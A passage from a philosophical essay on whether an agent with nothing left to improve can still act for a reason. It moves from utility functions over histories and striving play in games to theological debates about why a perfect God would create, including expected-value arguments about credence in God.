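The first function gives both successful endings a score of 1, so it recommends carrying the ball, the surer method. If a machine will put the ball in the hole at nightfall whatever she does, both methods score 1, and so does going to sleep. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes the general point that if an agent acts over several steps and values only the final state, every way of acting is optimal when all final states have the same value.

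Adding her scorecard and her memories to the final state would not fix the first function, because a machine could forge the card and implant the memories. To distinguish a real round from a perfect forgery, the function has to depend on what happened earlier, which a comprehensive outcome includes.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) confirms that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can assign utilities to whole histories without further assumptions. But the theorem then allows every ranking of histories, so some utility function will fit anything an agent does, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also points out. The golfer's function avoids this problem because the rules of golf fix its scores before she plays.

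A compromise is to score each step as it happens and add up the scores. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies scores that depend only on the current state, the act and the next state. They can penalise picking up the ball, but they can't represent every preference about how a game should go. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a case in which the acceptable policies are those that choose different acts in two states. For example, the gardener might want to use a wooden club on one hole and an iron on the other, in either order. On the second hole, the iron must score more if she used the wood first, and the wood must score more if she used the iron first. The score can't satisfy both conditions unless the state includes which club she used first. A function of whole histories can give 1 to a round with two different clubs and 0 to any other.

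### Wanting to win and wanting to play

A function of histories can therefore represent a preference for playing golf. Striving play is harder to represent, because the player's attitude to winning changes when the game begins.

Suppose a racquetball player enjoys a match most when it is even. If her chance of winning is p, let the value of the match be

4p(1 − p)

An even match scores 1. If lessons would raise her chance to 0.9, the score would fall to 0.36, so she should refuse them. But if she applied the same formula during a match, she would start losing points on purpose whenever she got ahead, much as the boy gave away his Monopoly money. We can prevent this by calculating p at the start of the match and giving a score of 0 to any match in which she doesn't try her best. With these changes, she should still refuse the lessons but play every shot to win.

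A utility function that scores a player only on whether she tries her best still leaves out her desire to win. On the last point of a match, her shot hits the top of her opponent's racket, and she can only watch where the ball lands. She has already tried her best, so the function gives the same score whether she wins or loses. But a player who is absorbed in the match wants the ball to land in her favour.

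A small bonus for winning would represent this wish but misdescribe her attitude before the match. A match has a value of 0.96 whether her chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.6, so a pure striving player would not care which of two such matches she played. With the bonus, she would prefer the one she was more likely to win. Before the match she is indifferent between a hard-fought win and an equally hard-fought loss, but during it she prefers the win, so no single utility function can represent her preferences at both times.

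We therefore need two functions to describe her wants fully. The outer function scores whole histories, including whether she played wholeheartedly. It gives her a reason to adopt the inner function, which scores winning and applies only until the match ends. On a representational view in which we infer preferences only from choices, the outer function may be enough, since she cannot act on her wish about the last ball. But if utility measures strength of desire, leaving out the inner function would omit a real desire.

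### Whether a solved world is at its ceiling

Bostrom's definition of a solved world allows for some people's preferences to go unsatisfied. Two billionaires may each want to own the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them both. The one with the smaller yacht is below his maximum utility, though he may be unable to do anything about it.

The answer for the gardener depends on her utility function. If she cares only that ten trees are alive, and the machines will keep them alive whatever she does, even if she orders one cut down, then her utility is at its maximum.

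If she also cares about how things come about, she has more to gain. The world may end up with the same number of pears whether she sleeps all afternoon or grows a pear for her neighbour, but the second history can have higher utility for her. She is then below her maximum utility and can still raise it, even though nothing needs doing and machines can do every task better than she can.

She could still reach her ceiling later if she wanted only a limited number of such experiences. *Book Review* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that Shakespeare might stop being interesting to someone after a few decades of study. But he thinks a cup of tea on her 200th birthday may be worth as much as one she drank a century earlier. If each cup adds the same amount to the value of her life, she will always have a reason to drink another.

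## A perfect being: reasons to act when nothing can be made better

In a solved world, the gardener can still make her life go better by growing a pear for her neighbour herself. Philosophers of religion have long discussed an agent who cannot improve anything. Many theists believe that God is unsurpassably good and lacks nothing, and that he freely created a universe when he could have created nothing. But if reality was already as good as it could be, creating a universe did not improve it, and it is unclear what reason God had to create one. The puzzle is useful here whether or not God exists, because it concerns whether an agent who cannot improve anything could act for a reason.

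The puzzle arises only if utility measures goodness. If utility only summarised God's preferences, and he preferred to create, then creating would score higher and he would be below his ceiling until he created. Unsurpassable goodness is not enough either. A gardener with ten trees may be unable to do any better, but she is not at her ceiling if she is free to cut one down, because she could still make things worse. In *Why Did The One Not Remain Within Itself?*, Mark Johnston (2019) treats God's goodness as undiminishable too, so no act can make reality better or worse.

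### Manifesting goodness without increasing it

Johnston distinguishes two kinds of reason. A decisive reason, which he also calls coercive, outweighs the reasons for every alternative. An adequate reason is at least as strong as the reasons for any alternative. Suppose a shopper needs a fountain pen and finds two identical ones at the same price. Her need is an adequate reason to buy the one on the left, but not a decisive one, because it supports buying the other just as well. If God responds perfectly to reasons, a decisive reason to create would have made creation inevitable, but with a merely adequate reason he could rationally have created or refrained.

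Most of the reasons people have for making things would not apply to God, since he had no need to meet and no fault to correct. He also could not have created particular creatures, such as the angel Gabriel, out of love for them, because until he created them there was nobody to love. On Johnston's account, God created to manifest his goodness, not to increase it. The medieval theologian Bonaventure similarly held that God made the world to display and share his glory, not to add to it.

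This is like the suggestion that the gardener could thank her neighbour out of respect, without making anything better, except that God's reason does involve a result. He wants to invite creatures to share in his joy, which would be very good for them, and he can do that only if there are creatures. So the account does not show that an agent can have a reason unconnected with any result. But if it is right, an act can bring about something worth having without making reality as a whole any better.

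If God had a reason to create and none to refrain, creating would seem to be the only rational choice, so the account still has to explain why his reason was not decisive. One explanation is that the risk of evil counted against creating. To manifest his goodness fully, God had to make free beings, who might turn against the good. The account rules out any risk of making reality worse, so the risk of evil has to count in some other way, for instance because some wrongs ought never to happen, whatever good comes later. Another explanation is that the values of creating and refraining are too different to compare.

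Johnston also considers the case in which nothing offsets the reason to create. He treats creating and refraining as two ways for God to affirm his own goodness, and draws on Georg Cantor's mathematics of infinite collections to argue that the additional reason to create does not give God more reason to create than to refrain. For example, the whole numbers from 0 up include a number that those from 1 up do not, but the two collections are the same size because we can pair them off completely, 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and so on. If the reason to affirm unsurpassable goodness is infinite in a similar way, adding another reason may not make it greater.

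But even if the two sides are equal in size, a rational agent could choose to create because of a consideration that favours only creating, provided that everything in favour of refraining also favours creating. The gardener could reason the same way about two lotteries with equal expected utility if one always gave one more tree than the other. The other two explanations avoid this objection because each includes a consideration that favours only refraining.

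### Whether perfect bliss leaves room for a reason

The theologian Bertrand Brasnett argued that a God in perfect bliss, "happily static and statically happy", would have no reason to create. A more recent version of this argument challenges classical theists, who believe that God is impassible, meaning that nothing outside him can influence him or add to his happiness. It uses three claims that they accept:

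- God is impassible.
- God is perfectly rational, so he always acts for a reason.
- God created the universe.

The second and third claims imply that God created the universe for a reason. That reason can't be the value of creatures, because they are outside God and an impassible God cannot be influenced by them. It also can't be a wish for something he lacked, because he lacked nothing. If there is no other candidate, he created the universe for no reason, which contradicts the two claims. One way to avoid the contradiction is to give up impassibility.

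Bliss removes reasons that depend on unsatisfied desires, but value-based accounts allow other reasons, so bliss alone would not produce the contradiction. The neighbour's help could be a reason for the gardener to thank him even if she were perfectly content. The argument therefore also relies on impassibility, to rule out the value of creatures as God's reason. Even then, a classical theist can adopt Johnston's answer, since God's wish to manifest his own goodness would come from God himself.

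A defender of the argument might reply that God would have been just as good if he had created nothing, so his goodness cannot explain why he created. This reply works only if a reason must explain why an agent did one thing rather than another. But an adequate reason only explains why the choice made sense, and the opposite choice might have made sense too.

*To What Extent Must Creatures Return to the One?* (Cohoe 2022) defends a similar point with the example of Bach's Mass in B Minor. We can explain the Mass by Bach's mastery of music without explaining why he didn't write a different one. The comparison works well for God's choice between one universe and another, but less well for the choice between a universe and nothing, because a composer who wrote nothing would have left his talent unexpressed. But Cohoe points out that many Christians and Platonists think God, or the first principle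 of reality, necessarily expresses itself in some way before any contingent universe exists. For Aquinas, the Father eternally generates the Son. On this view, God would have expressed his goodness perfectly even without a universe, so he was under less pressure to create one.

### Creating on a whim

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to deny that a perfectly rational agent always acts for a reason. In *Why might God create?*, Mawson (2022) imagines choosing among ties that all go equally well with his white shirt and grey suit. Navy blue is his favourite colour, which gives him a reason to wear the navy tie, but he picks another colour on a whim. Mawson calls this choice arational, because he makes it for no reason, but not irrational. His liking for navy is what the philosopher Mark Murphy calls a justifying reason (a permitting reason in the terms used here), so he can set it aside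 without making a mistake.

A choice can be whimsical in one respect and not in another. Convention may give Mawson a reason to wear a tie with his suit, even if he chooses the colour on a whim. With a more casual jacket, he might also decide on a whim whether to wear a tie at all. Similarly, the guest who picks one of several identical sweets has a reason to take a sweet, but chooses which one on a whim. Mawson thinks God could be whimsical at every level, and so could create a universe for no reason at all. Mawson acknowledges that this is controversial, and also describes ways God could have had reasons.

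For example, Mawson suggests that if God had created nothing, reality would have had a certain "value-purity", because it would have contained nothing less than perfect. God could have refrained from creating to preserve this purity, or created for some other permitting reason.

Alternatively, God might have had requiring reasons that balanced each other. Suppose a man has promised to meet one friend on time when another friend has a minor accident. If his reasons for keeping the promise and for helping are equally strong, he may do either, but he may not skip both to enjoy a walk. His reason to help is a requiring reason, but here it is adequate, not decisive. Mawson doubts that God had any requiring reasons in choosing whether to create.

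If God can create on a whim, the argument from perfect bliss fails, because perfect rationality does not require him to have a reason for everything he does. Theists might not welcome this solution, because many of them think it an advantage of their view that the universe exists for a reason. Some philosophers also think that nobody can freely do something she has no reason to do. If they are right, God would not be acting freely when he created on a whim.

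The tie example may also seem convincing only because so little depends on its colour, whereas a universe contains the lives of all its creatures. But if creation makes reality neither better nor worse, a critic can't accuse God of being careless with the goodness of reality, and has to object on behalf of the creatures, whose lives might go well or badly.

### Whether creation adds value

Many contemporary theists reject the assumption that creation adds no value. They think God created the universe to add value, such as the value of creatures or of his cooperation with them. This is compatible with God being unsurpassable in the sense that no being could be better than him. God and a universe together might still be better than God alone, just as a gallery might improve by acquiring a second painting even if no painting could be better than its first.

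The comparison works only if God is one good thing among others. On Johnston's Neoplatonic view, God is goodness itself and everything else is good by sharing in it. New creatures would then be new expressions of the same goodness, much as reprinting a poem produces more copies but not another poem. Someone could accept this and still think the copies matter, because more people can read the poem.

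If creation adds value, God had a reason to create. But he was then below the maximum of goodness before he created, and it is less clear how he could rationally have refrained. If one possible universe is better than all the others, he seems to have a decisive reason to create that one, and Leibniz's arguments lead toward this conclusion. If every universe he might choose has a better alternative, he is like the second gardener, who would always do better with one more tree.

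In *Why the One Did Not Remain Within Itself*, Timothy O'Connor (2022) responded to Johnston with a position between these two. According to Cohoe, O'Connor agrees that creation manifests God's goodness and does not add to the value of reality. But he accepts that God inevitably creates something, and holds that God still has some freedom because there are infinitely many ways to do it. He also thinks God wants to make things better for whatever sentient creatures there are. This is compatible with reality's value already being at its maximum, provided that something can be better for a creature without making reality as a whole better.

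Cohoe objects that this leaves God less free than it seems. If union with God is the best thing that can happen to these creatures, and God wants to make things better for them, he apparently has to do everything he can to unite them with him. Their happiness would then no longer be a free gift. God could achieve it in infinitely many ways, but that doesn't help much, just as having infinitely many ways to pay a tip doesn't make the tip optional.

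Cohoe contrasts this with a weaker requirement in Aquinas, that God must give each creature what its nature calls for. A mollusc needs surroundings in which it can feed, grow and reproduce, but it doesn't need union with God. But Cohoe thinks Aquinas may face the same difficulty, because Aquinas also says the happiness of creatures who enjoy God has a kind of infinite dignity. A universe with such creatures would seem better than one with only molluscs.

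Pearce (2022), in *God's Perfect Will*, argues that O'Connor does not go far enough in criticising Johnston. He finds the Neoplatonic view promising as an explanation of why God would create anything, but thinks it does not help explain how God could be free or why there is evil. He adds that the same view helped lead Ibn Sina and Leibniz to conclude that God necessarily creates the best possible world. Johnston (2022), in *Divine Self-Manifestation*, replies to O'Connor and Pearce, and Rogers (2022), in *God Does the Best*, discusses O'Connor's position from a Neoplatonic standpoint.

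The problem of freedom matters less for the gardener's case than for theology. If God had to manifest his goodness, he still had a reason to do so. If that reason was decisive even though creation improved nothing, it would be a requiring reason at maximum utility, like the reason not to read a neighbour's diary when nobody will ever know. So O'Connor and Pearce could both be right about divine freedom without undermining the claim that an agent can have a reason to act when nothing can get better.

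### Whether a chance of God makes every act equal

If such a God exists, human beings can't improve reality either. *Why God is Not a Consequentialist* (1993) had already argued that nobody can consistently assert both orthodox Christianity and consequentialism, although John Stuart Mill thought they were compatible. Johnston extends the problem to people who merely think God might exist. He argues that if we have any defensible credence above zero in an unsurpassable and undiminishable God, all our acts have the same expected utility, namely zero. An act's expected utility here is its probability-weighted contribution to the goodness of reality as a whole.

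If he is right, we cannot choose between acts by asking which would improve reality more, so we need another standard. He proposes holiness, which involves putting the good before one's own good. He regards the argument as a practical reason to believe in God, since God would provide this standard.

To test the claim, let c be a person's credence in such a God, and let d(a) be the amount that act a would contribute to reality if there were no such God. The act contributes nothing if God exists, so its expected contribution is

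c × 0 + (1 − c) × d(a) = (1 − c) × d(a)

Suppose that without God, giving money to a clinic would contribute 10, planting flowers in a park would contribute 4, and poisoning a well would contribute −10.

| Act | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the clinic | 10 | 7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Plant flowers | 4 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Poison the well | −10 | −7 | −0.1 | 0 |

The three acts rank in the same order for every credence below 1 that God exists. Choices between gambles also stay the same, since the formula multiplies every score by the same positive number. The acts all tie at zero only if the person is certain that God exists. This is another case of the rule that an agent is at the ceiling only if every option is certain to lead to one of the best outcomes.

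A high credence in God could still affect what someone should do if she also cares about things other than the goodness of reality. Suppose she gives her own comfort a weight of 1 whether or not God exists, and she would lose that comfort by giving to the clinic. She should give if her credence in God is 0.3, since the expected improvement to reality is 7, but not if her credence is 0.99, since the expected improvement is then only 0.1. The possibility of God can therefore weaken reasons to improve reality relative to other reasons, but it does not remove them.

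### Whether infinite value would save the claim

One might try to rescue the claim by adding that God's goodness is infinite. Johnston does describe it that way, and his use of Cantor suggests how the premise might help. Suppose reality has infinite value if God exists, and a finite value of W + d(a) if he does not. The expected value of reality after act a is then

c × ∞ + (1 − c) × (W + d(a)) = ∞

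for every act and every credence above zero. This does make all acts tie, even for someone who gives God a one in a billion chance.

A similar problem affects Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A contributor to Internet Infidels, a website critical of religion, objects that the Wager gives infinite utility to every course of action available to someone considering it. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes one argument for this conclusion. Someone who doesn't believe now might come to believe later, so not believing now also has an infinite expected reward.

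But the infinite premise doesn't imply Johnston's claim that the expected contribution of every act is zero. The formula gives the total value of reality, so to find what an act contributes we would have to subtract the total without it. That means subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined in this arithmetic. If we instead calculate the contribution separately for each possibility, it is zero if God exists and d(a) if he doesn't. The expected contribution is then (1 − c) × d(a), as before.

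Giving to the clinic is just as good as planting flowers if God exists and better if he doesn't, so a person who cares about the goodness of reality has a reason to prefer it. This answers a defender who says that a tie in total value is enough, whatever the size of the contributions. The totals tie because adding a finite amount to infinity makes no difference in this arithmetic, so the calculation loses information that the person has.

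Other number systems preserve that information. Pruss mentions non-standard analysis and John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers but keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Let the value of reality be an infinite number G if God exists, whichever act she chooses. The expected totals for the clinic and the flowers are then

c × G + (1 − c) × (W + 10) and c × G + (1 − c) × (W + 4)

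They differ by 6(1 − c), which is 4.2 if c is 0.3. This calculation needs the separate assumption that her act leaves G unchanged, because in these systems G + 1 is greater than G. Infinite value therefore no longer guarantees that reality is unsurpassable, but the difference between the acts remains even if we assume that it is.

So the infinite premise produces a tie only on one way of doing the arithmetic, and it never makes the expected contribution of every act zero. That result would follow if we assumed that human acts also contribute nothing in a world without God, but then the chance that God exists would play no part in the argument.

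The conclusion follows for someone who is certain that such a God exists. She can't choose between the clinic and the flowers by asking which will improve reality as a whole. But if creatures can be better off without reality as a whole being better, as O'Connor's position requires, she may still have a reason to give to the clinic, because its patients will be better off.
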